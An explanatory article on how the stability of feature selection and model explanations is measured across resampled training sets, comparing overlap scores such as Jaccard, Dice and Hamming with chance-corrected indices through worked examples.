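# Stability of feature selection and explanations as training data grows: how it is measured and why it can mislead

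## Refitting a model and comparing the features it uses

The stability of feature selection is the degree to which a machine learning method picks the same input variables when retrained on a different sample of the same data. An input variable, or feature, is one column of a data table, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. Each row is an example and usually comes with an answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether the patient has a disease. The method chooses from *d* candidate features, and the training set size, *n*, is the number of examples used to fit one model.

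Many models use only some of the candidate features. These are the selected features, and *k* is their number. Lasso regression, a common example, predicts with a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) describes how this penalty shrinks some weights exactly to zero. Every unit of weight, even the first, adds λ to the penalty, so a feature gets no weight if including it would lower the error by less than it would raise the penalty. A larger λ usually leaves fewer features in the model.

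A decision tree uses only the features that appear in its tests. An example goes through a series of these tests, such as "is gene 12 above 0.4?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) equates with a one-sided decision tree. Common tree-building methods choose tests greedily from the top down. If two features are almost equally good for the first test, a handful of examples can determine which is chosen, and every test below it may change.

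Researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable model, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), they broadly agree that regression models, decision trees and rule-based models are comprehensible as long as they have few parameters. People read the short list of features in such a model as an account of what matters for the prediction, so it is awkward when a second training run produces a different list.

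### What a method reports about its features

Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2007), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, use "feature preference" for a method's output about the features, which can be a weight for each feature, a ranking, or a set. Sorting the weights gives a ranking, and cutting the ranking off at some point gives a set, but the weights can't be recovered from the set.

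Converting weights into a selected set of features can turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a method gives feature A the weight 0.90, B 0.50, C 0.31 and D 0.30, and an analyst keeps the top three, which are A, B and C. On a new training set, C falls to 0.30 and D rises to 0.31, so D replaces C. The weights have barely changed and only C and D have swapped ranks, but a third of the selected set is new. Whether the method counts as stable therefore depends partly on whether one compares weights, rankings or selected sets.

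Kalousis and his co-authors had already proposed a definition in 2005, in work that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, credit as the first to discuss the subject in depth. The 2005 work defines the stability of a selection algorithm as "the robustness of the feature preferences it produces to differences in ...", where all the training sets are drawn from the same joint probability distribution over features and answers. The definition covers only differences that arise by chance in sampling. If a hospital in another country treats different patients and a model trained there picks different features, the definition does not apply, because the distribution has changed. Stability in this sense is a property of a method applied to a certain kind of data, so a single fitted model does not have it, since there is nothing to compare the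 model with.

### Why people want it

Much of the demand for stable feature selection came from biology. A typical genomics dataset has thousands of candidate features and perhaps a hundred samples, and laboratory work starts from the genes or proteins selected. Kalousis and colleagues studied stability because biomedical experts spend considerable time and effort on the selected features and have less confidence in a set that changes radically when the data change slightly. The selected features can be unstable even when the predictions are accurate. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on three different train-test splits of a well-known cancer gene dataset and ranked the genes with SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the features. All three runs classified every test case correctly, but the top three genes differed from run to run,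 so a laboratory that could follow up only three genes would have studied a different set after each.

The other reason to measure stability is to judge whether an explanation can be trusted. Nogueira and colleagues argue that if tiny changes in the starting conditions lead to significantly different conclusions, the output may not reflect the true mechanism behind the data. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a large comparison of interpretation methods on tabular data, treats stability as a prerequisite for reliability but not proof of it. The study found that popular interpretation methods were often unstable, and notably less stable than the models' predictions.

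### Making new training sets out of one

The definition requires many training sets from the same source, but an analyst usually has one dataset and resamples it to imitate fresh draws. Barber and Samworth (2026) describe the two standard resampling schemes in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*.

To make a bootstrap sample, the analyst draws examples at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, usually until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some examples appear more than once and others never. With *n* examples and *n* draws, the chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*. This is close to 63.2% unless *n* is small, so a bootstrap sample of 1,000 examples holds about 632 different ones. To make a subsample, the analyst draws fewer examples than the dataset has and does not put them back, so there are no repeats. Meinshausen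 and Bühlmann use subsamples of half the dataset because that size most closely resembles the bootstrap and requires less computation.

A refit is one run of the same method on one such resampled training set, and *M* is the number of refits. Each refit has to select the features again. If the analyst selects them once on the full data and then only re-estimates their weights, every refit will use the same features, and comparing the refits won't measure how stable the selection is. Some methods also have a random component, such as a random starting point, and can select different features when run twice on the same data. Fixing the random seed separates that variation from the effect of the data.

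*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, an interpretable model in which a small tree for each feature can make that feature's effect depend on the values of others. The paper refits CALM on five cross-validation folds, each holding 80% of the rows, and on 20 bootstrap samples. All five folds agreed on whether a feature's effect needed splitting at all for 77% of the 376 features, and on the complete tree for 71%. Agreement was one to three percentage points lower with the bootstrap samples, which change the data more. Measured stability therefore depends on how much the resampling changes the data and how detailed the comparison is.

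### The table of refits

When each refit outputs a set of features, a table can record the results, with one row per refit and one column per candidate feature. An entry is 1 if the refit selected the feature and 0 if it did not.

Suppose there are ten candidate features, A to J, and four refits. The first and third refits select {A, B, C}, the second selects {A, B, D}, and the fourth selects {A, C, E}. So there are *d* = 10 candidate features and *M* = 4 refits, and each refit selects *k* = 3 features.

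| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection frequency | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row gives each feature's selection frequency, which is the number of ones in its column divided by *M*, the number of refits. Every refit selects A, so its frequency is 1, and none selects F to J, so their frequencies are 0. The refits differ only on B, C, D and E. The frequencies add up to 3, the average number of features selected per refit. The two figures are equal in any such table because both are the total number of ones divided by *M*.

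The rows show which features each refit selected together, information that is lost in the frequencies. D appears only in the refit that lacks C, and E only in the refit that lacks B. Four refits are far too few to conclude that D substitutes for C, but a reader who saw only the frequencies would have no reason to suspect it.

A stability score is a single number calculated from the table alone. *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, a web page that accompanies the work of Nogueira and colleagues, computes a score from an uploaded table without the original data or the feature names.

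Real tables are larger and messier. *Solutions to Instability Problems with Sequential Wrapper-based Approaches to Feature Selection* (Dunne, Cunningham and Azuaje, 2002) prints part of one for a yeast gene dataset with 997 samples and 20 candidate features. The selection method starts with no features and adds one at a time for as long as each addition improves a classifier's accuracy. The method is deterministic, so all the variation came from the resampling. The twenty printed rows contain between 5 and 14 ones, so *k*, the number of selected features, varied almost threefold between refits. Over 200 resampled runs, two features were selected every time and another only three times.

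### Other things called stability

Barber and Samworth note that statistics and neighbouring fields use many notions of stability, under various names. Three are easy to confuse with the stability of feature selection.

In learning theory, stability concerns how well a model predicts. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, compare a model trained on a full training set with one trained on the same set minus one example. A method has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on any test case by at most β. They call a method stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and they use this property to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases.

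Kalousis and colleagues point out that different training samples can lead to very different feature sets that still yield the same predictions, especially when the features are highly redundant, meaning that several carry nearly the same information. The prediction concordance of two refits is the share of new cases on which they make the same prediction, and it can be high even when their feature sets barely overlap. Two refits can also select the same features but give them different weights, and so disagree about many cases. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) uses "feature stability" in a different sense, to mean how little a model's output changes when features are removed.

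"Stability" is also used for explanations of single predictions, where the model stays fixed and the input changes. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) explain a model's predictions for an input and a close neighbour, then divide the distance between the two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. The largest ratio within a small neighbourhood measures how fragile the explanation is. In one of their tests, an image classifier gave the same breed a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of a dog and 0.7307 for an almost indistinguishable copy, but the maps of which pixels mattered looked very different.

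This kind of robustness applies only to local explanations, which cover a single case. A global explanation describes the whole model and, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes, does not change with the input. Evidence about one kind of explanation does not carry over to the other. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict how students will answer, reports that the overall ranking of features was very similar across cross-validation folds. Its authors caution that they have not tested whether the explanation for an individual student would stay stable under a different split of the data.

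Stability selection has the most misleading name of the three, because it is a way of choosing features. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's version, the analyst runs a method such as the lasso on many random half-size subsamples, over a range of penalties λ, and records how often each feature is selected at each penalty. The procedure keeps the features whose highest selection frequency reaches a cutoff. For the four refits above, a cutoff of 0.7 would keep A, B and C, and 0.8 would keep only A. The result is a set of features, whereas a stability score for the same table is a number that measures how consistently the method selects features.

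Their demonstration used 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes as candidate features. They shuffled the values of 4,082 genes across the samples and left six intact, so any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production could only be accidental. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty tuned for prediction by cross-validation, included 14 of the shuffled genes. Only three of the six intact genes stood out by the size of their weights, while at least four stood out by selection frequency. The paper also proves, under added assumptions, a limit on the expected number of false selections. Stability selection is itself a feature selection method, so an analyst can refit it on resampled data and score its stability like that of any other. Nogueira and colleagues propose using such scores to choose its settings.

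## Scores built from the overlap between feature sets

A common way to compute a stability score from a table of refits is to choose a formula for the similarity of two feature sets, apply it to every pair of refits and average the results. *M* refits make *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so the four refits in the example above make six, and 100 would make 4,950. Dunne and colleagues introduced this method in 2002, and by 2018 Nogueira and colleagues had found eight other similarity formulas proposed for it.

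### Jaccard, Dice and Hamming

Suppose two refits each select a set of features. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Dice similarity divides the number of shared features by the average size of the two sets. Relative Hamming similarity is the fraction of all candidate features that both refits select or both leave out.

In the example, refits 1 and 3 select the same three features, refits 2 and 4 share only A, and the other four pairs share two each. The average intersection is therefore (3 + 1 + 4 × 2)/6 = 2 features out of 3.

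| Similarity | Formula | 1 shared | 2 shared | 3 shared | Average over the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | *r* / (*k*₁ + *k*₂ − *r*) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Dice | 2*r* / (*k*₁ + *k*₂) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hamming | 1 − (*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 2*r*) / *d* | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

Stability scores of 0.53 and 0.80 both describe the same four refits, but a reader who saw only the first would probably think the method mediocre, and one who saw only the second would think it good.

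The Hamming score is highest because it counts features that no refit selected, such as F to J, as agreement. Adding 90 candidate features that no refit selected would raise the Hamming score from 0.80 to 0.98 and leave Jaccard and Dice unchanged. In a dataset with 4,088 genes, two three-gene sets with no overlap have a Hamming similarity of 0.9985.

Jaccard and Dice don't count the features that both refits leave out. For a single pair of sets, either score can be calculated from the other, since Jaccard equals Dice/(2 − Dice), but Jaccard is lower unless the sets are identical or disjoint. Dice is easier to interpret when both sets are the same size, because it is then the fraction of each set's features that are also in the other.

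*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) ranks the diagnosis codes in health records by how useful they are for predicting opioid use disorder, and reports the mean pairwise Jaccard similarity of the top 100 codes across bootstrap samples. The most stable method scored 0.983, and the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, scored 0.689. Two lists of 100 codes with a Jaccard similarity of 0.689 share about 82 codes, so the same overlap looks better when reported as the percentage of each list that is shared, about 82%.

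Two more formulas, Ochiai's *r*/√(*k*₁*k*₂) and the "percentage of overlapping genes", *r*/*k*₁, differ from Dice only when the sets differ in size. *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (Nogueira and Brown, 2016) proposed the Pearson correlation coefficient, which can be computed between two rows of zeros and ones. Other formulas subtract the overlap expected by chance or give partial credit when one refit selects a near-duplicate of a feature the other selected. Rankings and weights have their own similarity measures.

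Some analysts compare each refit with the model fitted to the full dataset instead of comparing the refits with one another. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026), which studies models of survival time, computes the Jaccard similarity between the set selected from the full data and the set from each bootstrap sample. If the full data in the running example had led to {A, B, C}, the four similarities would be 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The average over pairs of refits is only 0.53, so a paper that reports "mean Jaccard" needs to specify which comparison it used.

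### Counting feature by feature

An analyst can also start from the columns of the table, which give the selection frequencies. A frequency near 0 or 1 means that the refits nearly all agree about a feature, and a frequency of 0.5 means that they are evenly split. Nogueira and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these frequencies to the pairwise comparisons:

average intersection = *k̄* − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*_d²)

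Here *k̄* is the mean number of features selected per refit, and *s*_f² is the sample variance of the zeros and ones in the column for feature *f*. This variance equals *p*_f(1 − *p*_f) × *M*/(*M* − 1), where *p*_f is the feature's selection frequency.

In the example, A and F to J have a variance of zero because every refit selects A and none selects F to J. B and C have a frequency of 0.75, and D and E have a frequency of 0.25, so each of these four has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 × 4/3 = 0.25. The four variances add up to 1. Subtracting this from 3 gives 2, the average intersection found by comparing pairs.

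A counting argument shows why this works. If *m* of the *M* refits select a feature, the probability that two different refits chosen at random both select it is (*m*/*M*) × (*m* − 1)/(*M* − 1). For B this is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5, which equals B's frequency minus its variance, 0.75 − 0.25. The same relation holds for any feature. Summed over all features, the probabilities give the average intersection, the frequencies give *k̄*, and the variances give the sum that the theorem subtracts.

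For a given average number of selected features, more overlap between feature sets means less variance in which features are selected. Nogueira and colleagues treat whether a feature is selected in each refit as a yes-or-no outcome with an unknown probability of "yes", like the toss of a biased coin. An analyst's refits are a sample of those outcomes, so a stability score estimates a true value and has a margin of error. Nogueira and colleagues remark that authors rarely acknowledge this.

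The theorem also makes some scores quicker to compute. The Hamming score is always 1 minus twice the average variance per candidate feature, which in the example is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.80. When every refit selects *k* features, the Dice score is 1 minus the summed variances divided by *k*, or 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Both can be calculated from the column totals alone, instead of the 499,500 comparisons needed to compare 1,000 refits in pairs, so neither score depends on which features the refits selected together.

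Jaccard does depend on that, because it isn't proportional to the overlap. When two identical sets of three features change to differ in one feature, their score falls from 1 to 0.5, so a collection with many identical sets scores well. Suppose that four of five refits select {A, B, C} and the fifth selects {D, E, F}. In a second collection, all five refits select A and B, and each adds a different third feature.

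| Five refits, ten candidate features | Average intersection | Jaccard | Dice | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical sets, one disjoint | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| A and B in every set, third feature always different | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The first collection is more stable according to Jaccard, but the second is more stable according to Dice and Hamming. All the calculations are correct. An analyst who wants the whole set to recur may prefer the Jaccard ranking, and one who wants to know which individual features to rely on may prefer the ranking from Dice and Hamming.

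An average also doesn't show whether all refits agree moderately or split into groups that select different features. In the first collection above, the average is 0.60, but six of the ten similarities are 1 and four are 0. *Band-Selection Stability and Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2026) keeps some of this information by reporting the median and interquartile range of its similarities. It applies six methods for choosing 25 of 128 wavelength bands to ten sets of image regions, which gives 45 Jaccard similarities per method.

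Several published scores use frequencies directly. Lausser and co-authors proposed the sum of the squared selection frequencies divided by *k*, which gives 0.75 for the running example. This is the Dice calculation, except that each refit is also compared with itself. Those self-comparisons always match perfectly, so four refits with no features in common would still score 0.25. Křížek and co-authors computed the entropy of the frequencies of whole sets, which measures how evenly the refits are spread over different sets. It is 0 when all the sets are identical and 1.5 bits for the running example. Unlike the other scores, it goes up as stability goes down.

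### What a score should satisfy

With so many formulas available, Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, listed three properties that a similarity measure for two feature sets of equal size should have before constructing one. Nogueira and colleagues extended the list to five properties that apply to a whole table of refits, however the score is calculated. One of them, correction for chance, requires random selection to get the same score on average regardless of how many features it picks. The other four concern how the score behaves on a given table.

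A score should be defined for any collection of feature sets, including sets of different sizes. Kuncheva's index isn't, because its formula uses a single size *k* for both sets, so it can't be used with an ordinary lasso, which may select eight features in one refit and eleven in the next. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), a study of microbiome data, regards all five properties as desirable in any reasonable setting. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) treats this property as optional, since many studies fix the number of selected features in advance. Both positions seem defensible, but a study that compares a lasso with a top-20 ranking needs a score that allows sets of different sizes.

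The score should also be monotone, which Nogueira and colleagues define as strictly decreasing in the variances of the columns. A score by Goh and Wong violates this most plainly, because it averages the selection frequency over all candidate features, and that average is always *k̄*/*d*. Any table with ten candidate features and three selected per refit gets 0.30, whether the refits agree completely or not at all. Křížek's entropy violates it less obviously. If two refits select {A, B} and two select {C, D}, the entropy is 1 bit. If the first two select {A, C} instead, it is still 1 bit, although all four refits now select C and the summed variance has halved.

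Monotonicity is the most debatable of the four. Nogueira and colleagues say that it defines what a score should measure and that others could define it differently, so they don't reject a score for lacking it. They class Jaccard as monotone because it rises when the overlap of a pair grows and the set sizes stay the same. The two collections of five refits above show that this condition is weaker than the property as they state it, because the collection with the larger summed variance, 1.2 against 1.0, has the higher Jaccard score. Bulinski (2024), in *Stability properties of feature selection measures*, proves that the score Nogueira and colleagues propose may also fail to be monotone, although a different form of monotonicity holds. Their score divides the average variance by a quantity that depends on how many features the refits select, so a table with fewer selected features can have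 both a lower variance and a lower score.

The requirement for fixed bounds is less controversial. A score's highest and lowest possible values should be constants that don't depend on *d* or *k*, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether a value is high. The maximum of Křížek's entropy changes with the number of refits and the number of possible sets. With three of ten features selected, it is 2 bits for four refits and about 6.6 bits for 100. A measure by Wald and co-authors has a minimum of 1 − *d* for a single pair of refits, reached when one selects all but one of the features and the other selects only the missing one. With 1,000 candidate features, one such pair contributes −999 to the average.

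Finally, the score should reach its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then. Wald's measure can also reach its maximum when the sets differ. If half the refits select {A, B, C} and the other half {A, B}, it gives a perfect 1, because its formula treats a set contained in another as a complete match. A measure by Lustgarten and co-authors can give identical sets less than the maximum, by an amount that depends on their size. With ten candidate features, refits that all select the same three features score 0.7, and refits that all select the same five score 0.5, although both selections are perfectly stable.

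### Fifteen published scores

Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 stability scores in a literature search in early 2018 and checked which of the five properties each one had. None had all five, or even the four other than monotonicity.

| Score | Properties it lacks, according to Nogueira and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Hamming, Jaccard, Dice, Ochiai, percentage of overlapping genes | Correction for chance |
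| Kuncheva | Defined for sets of any size |
| Lustgarten | Maximum only and always for identical sets |
| Percentage of overlapping genes, chance-corrected version | Bounds |
| Wald | Bounds; maximum |
| Relative weighted consistency (Somol and Novovičová) | Maximum; correction for chance |
| Lausser | Defined for sets of any size; correction for chance |
| Guzmán-Martínez and Alaiz-Rodríguez | Defined for sets of any size; monotone |
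| Goh, Davis | Monotone; maximum; correction for chance |
| Křížek | Everything except the maximum |

The raw overlap scores in the first row, including the three in the running example, have every property except correction for chance. The four pairwise scores that do correct for chance each lack some other property. Nogueira and colleagues designed a new score to have all five, and the microbiome study uses it for that reason.

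They also warn that having so many scores to choose from can bias the literature, because researchers may favour, perhaps unintentionally, whichever one makes their method look most stable. They credit the concern to Boulesteix and Slawski (2009), in *Stability and aggregation of ranked gene lists*, which warns about a related choice, the statistic used to rank genes. Boulesteix and Slawski applied five ranking statistics to a leukaemia dataset with 12,265 genes, and only one gene was in the top ten of all five. A researcher with a favourite gene could keep trying statistics until that gene appeared in the top ten, and they argue that choosing the statistic after seeing the results "should be banned".

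Analysts may also be tempted to choose a stability score after seeing the results, and software makes this easy. Nogueira and colleagues mention an R package that offers seven stability measures with no guidance on when to use each. The more recent *stabm* package is better documented, and its RDocumentation page lists each measure's minimum and maximum and whether it corrects for chance. Even so, an analyst with the four refits of the running example could truthfully report a stability of 0.30 (Goh), 0.53 (Jaccard), 0.67 (Dice), 0.75 (Lausser) or 0.80 (Hamming). Choosing the score before running the refits removes the temptation, and publishing the table of refits lets readers calculate the other scores.

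## How the number of features changes the score

Hamming, Jaccard and Dice scores all count features that two refits share by chance. For example, two refits that each select 8 of 10 features must share at least 6, because each leaves out only 2. To judge whether a score is high, an analyst needs to compare it with the score expected from random selection, which depends on how many features the method selects.

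### What random selection scores

Nogueira and colleagues define random selection with a null model in which each refit selects the same number of features as it actually did, but every set of that size is equally likely. This is equivalent to randomly shuffling the zeros and ones within each row of the table of refits.

Suppose that two refits each select *k* of the *d* candidate features at random. Each of the *k* features in the second set has a probability of *k*/*d* of also being in the first, so the expected number of shared features is *k* × *k*/*d*, or *k*²/*d*. Kuncheva gets the same result from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible overlap. In the running example, where each refit selects three of ten features, random selection would produce 0.9 shared features on average, while the four refits share 2.

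When two sets each contain *k* of the *d* available features, their Dice score is the number of shared features divided by *k*. If the features are selected at random, the score averages *k*/*d*, which is 0.2 for a method that selects two of ten features and 0.8 for one that selects eight.

The Hamming score is the fraction of features on which two refits agree, whether both select the feature or both leave it out. If each refit picks *k* of *d* features at random, they disagree about a given feature with probability 2(*k*/*d*)(1 − *k*/*d*), so the expected score is 1 minus that. For 10 features out of 1,000 it is about 0.98, although two random sets of that size usually share no features.

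Jaccard has no formula as simple, because it isn't proportional to the overlap, but its average can be worked out from the hypergeometric probabilities. With ten candidate features, the averages under random selection are:

| Features selected | Shared features | Dice | Jaccard | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
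| 8 | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Dice and Jaccard therefore give inflated scores to models that use many features. Hamming gives inflated scores to models that use very few features or nearly all of them, and is lowest for models that use half. Kuncheva found the same patterns for Jaccard and Hamming by simulating ten random orderings of the features, and argued that a score should be high only when the agreement exceeds what chance or the design of the comparison would produce.

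### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Kuncheva's remedy is to measure how much of the possible improvement over chance the refits achieve:

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

For two sets of *k* features that share *r*, the maximum overlap is *k* and the expected overlap is *k*²/*d*, so the index is

(*r* − *k*²/*d*) / (*k* − *k*²/*d*)

Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0 on average. For more than two refits, the analyst averages the index over all pairs. The average overlap in the running example is 2, so the index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9) ≈ 0.52.

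The same correction removes the disagreement between Dice and Hamming, which gave these refits 0.67 and 0.80. Random selection would score 0.30 on Dice and 0.58 on Hamming. Rescaling each measure so that its random average becomes 0 gives (0.67 − 0.30)/0.70 and (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42, and both equal 0.52. Jaccard, whose random average here is 0.20, still differs after the same rescaling, which turns its 0.53 into 0.42.

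A corrected score is negative when the refits overlap less than random sets would. With ten candidate features, two sets of three with none in common score −0.43. The lowest possible score for one pair is −1, which occurs when each refit selects a different half of the features. The average over many refits can't be far below zero, because that many sets can't all have so little overlap with one another. Nogueira and colleagues show that the average over *M* refits is never below −1/(*M* − 1).

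Kuncheva's index needs sets of equal size. The score that Nogueira and colleagues designed to have all five desirable properties, often called the Nogueira estimator, removes this restriction by working from the columns of the table:

1 − (average variance of the columns) / [(*k̄*/*d*)(1 − *k̄*/*d*)]

The numerator of the fraction is the average of the variances *s*_f² over all *d* features. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce if the refits selected *k̄* features on average. In the running example, the variances add up to 1, so their average is 0.1, and random selection would give 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score is 1 − 0.1/0.21, which is again 0.52. Nogueira and colleagues derive confidence intervals for their estimator and prove that it always equals Kuncheva's index when every refit selects the same number of features.

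The estimator also handles the case that Wald's measure gets wrong, in which half the refits select {A, B, C} and the other half select {A, B}. With four refits and ten candidate features, C has a variance of 0.33 and the others have none, so the average variance is 0.033. Randomly selecting 2.5 features on average would give 0.1875, so the score is 0.82 rather than a perfect 1.

When refits select different numbers of features, the correction lowers the score slightly too much. Nogueira and colleagues illustrate the null model with two refits that select one and two of three features. The formula gives an expected variance of 0.25 per feature. But one refit selects a given feature with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, so the probability that only one of them selects it is 5/9, and the true expected variance is 0.28. The average score under random selection is therefore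 −0.11 instead of 0. The error shrinks quickly as refits are added, and is about −0.0003 for 100 refits when half select 5 of 100 features and half select 15.

Recent papers use both corrected scores. *TangledFeatures* (2025) applies Kuncheva's index to equal-length lists of the features ranked highest by SHAP importance. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) treats the questions in a benchmark as features and selects a subset of them. It reports both the Nogueira estimator and a Hamming score.

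Raw scores remain common too, and they make it hard to compare lists of different lengths. In *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, the Jaccard similarity for a ranking based on SHAP values rises from 0.765 for the top 100 codes to 0.786 for the top 300. Longer lists also overlap more by chance, and how much of the increase this explains depends on the number of candidate codes. With 10,000 candidates, the scores corrected for chance would be roughly 0.87 for the top 100 and 0.88 for the top 300, so the longer list would still be slightly more stable. With 1,000 candidates, they would be roughly 0.85 and 0.83, so the longer list would be less stable.

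### Models that use every feature

A method that keeps every candidate feature gets a perfect 1 from Dice, Jaccard and Hamming on any data. Because it never leaves a feature out, these scores don't measure how consistently it chooses between features. Both corrected scores are undefined in this case, and also when no refit selects any feature, because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

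Kuncheva calls these cases trivial and suggests setting the index to 0 for completeness. Nogueira and colleagues exclude them, arguing that a selection procedure always returns some features but not all. *Select-then-Knock* (2026), a method for nominating biomarkers, sets the same condition when it relates the estimator to a more intuitive quantity, the probability that a feature selected in one refit also appears in a randomly drawn refit. That probability is 0.75 in the running example, including the chance of drawing the same refit twice.

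An analyst needs to know how many features were selected before drawing any conclusion from a raw score of 1. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares the features that four selection methods choose across five cross-validation folds. On a dataset about diamonds, every method has a Jaccard similarity of about 1.00, and the paper calls the selection perfectly stable. That result would be impressive if each method kept the same two columns in every fold, but methods that kept nearly all the columns would score close to 1 whatever they had learned from the data.

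Corrected scores are also hard to interpret when models select nearly all the features, because they then measure whether the models agree on what to leave out. The scores treat selecting and leaving out symmetrically, so exchanging all the zeros and ones in the table leaves them unchanged. For example, if two refits each select eight of ten features and share seven, Dice is 0.88, but the corrected score is only 0.38, the same as for two refits that each select two of the ten and share one.

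A method that barely selects can get a perfect corrected score. For example, a model might use every feature except those that never vary. If one of 100 columns holds the same value for every example, each refit leaves out that column and uses the other 99, so the corrected score is 1. Removing the constant column from the data makes the score undefined, although the model is the same.

### What the correction leaves in place

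Even after correction for chance, the score of a method that isn't completely random can depend heavily on how many features it selects.

Kuncheva ran a forward search ten times on a spam dataset with 57 features and 4,601 emails. Each run added one feature at a time until all 57 were in, and she computed the stability index at every size. When she averaged 100 evaluations for each candidate set, all ten runs added the frequency of the dollar sign first, so the index started at 1. It then dipped and was fairly high again near the end, where the runs tended to add the same features last, such as the frequencies of "you" and "receive". The method and data were the same at every size, so the stability an analyst reported would have depended on where they stopped the search.

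Three constructed examples show how this dependence arises.

#### (a) A few strong features and random filler

Suppose that only five of 100 candidate features are strong. A method always selects those five and picks any others it needs at random from the remaining 95. Two refits that each select *k* features then share the five strong ones and an average of (*k* − 5)²/95 others.

| Features selected | Average shared | Dice | Corrected score |
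|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 26.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 64.2 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The method identifies the strong features equally well in every row. Its corrected score falls from 1 to 0.21 because the analyst asked for 20 features instead of five, and most of a 20-feature list changes from one refit to the next. The lower score is a reasonable description of the whole list, but it doesn't show that the method became worse at finding strong features. At *k* = 20, five features still have a selection frequency of 1, while the others average about 0.16.

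Selecting too few features also lowers the score. If the method chose three of the five strong features at random, it would score 0.59. In this example, the score peaks when the number of selected features equals the number of strong features, which an analyst working with real data doesn't know.

Random filler also occurs in practice. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 datasets and gave each method an hour to return a set of fixed size. When a forward search ran out of time, the software filled the empty places with random features, and when a backward search did, the software removed features at random to reach the fixed size. Search-based methods scored only slightly above random selection, which Schäfer and colleagues attribute to these fallbacks. In simulations with six real features and 50 to 1,000 candidates, *Utilizing stability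 criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* found that stability fell clearly as the false positive rate rose, as in the table.

#### (b) Many interchangeable features

Suppose that 50 of the 100 candidate features are relevant and interchangeable, and the other 50 are useless. A method selects *k* features at random from the 50 relevant ones. Two refits then share *k*²/50 features on average, twice as many as if the method chose from all 100 at random. The corrected score simplifies to *k*/(100 − *k*).

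| Features selected | Average shared | Dice | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 32.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At *k* = 5, a method that never selects a useless feature scores 0.05, barely more than one that selects at random. At *k* = 50 it scores 1, because it selects every relevant feature. A longer list raises the score here but lowered it in example (a), so no single adjustment for list length could fix both. The low scores come from comparing features only by name. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* that scores of this kind underestimate stability when features are redundant.

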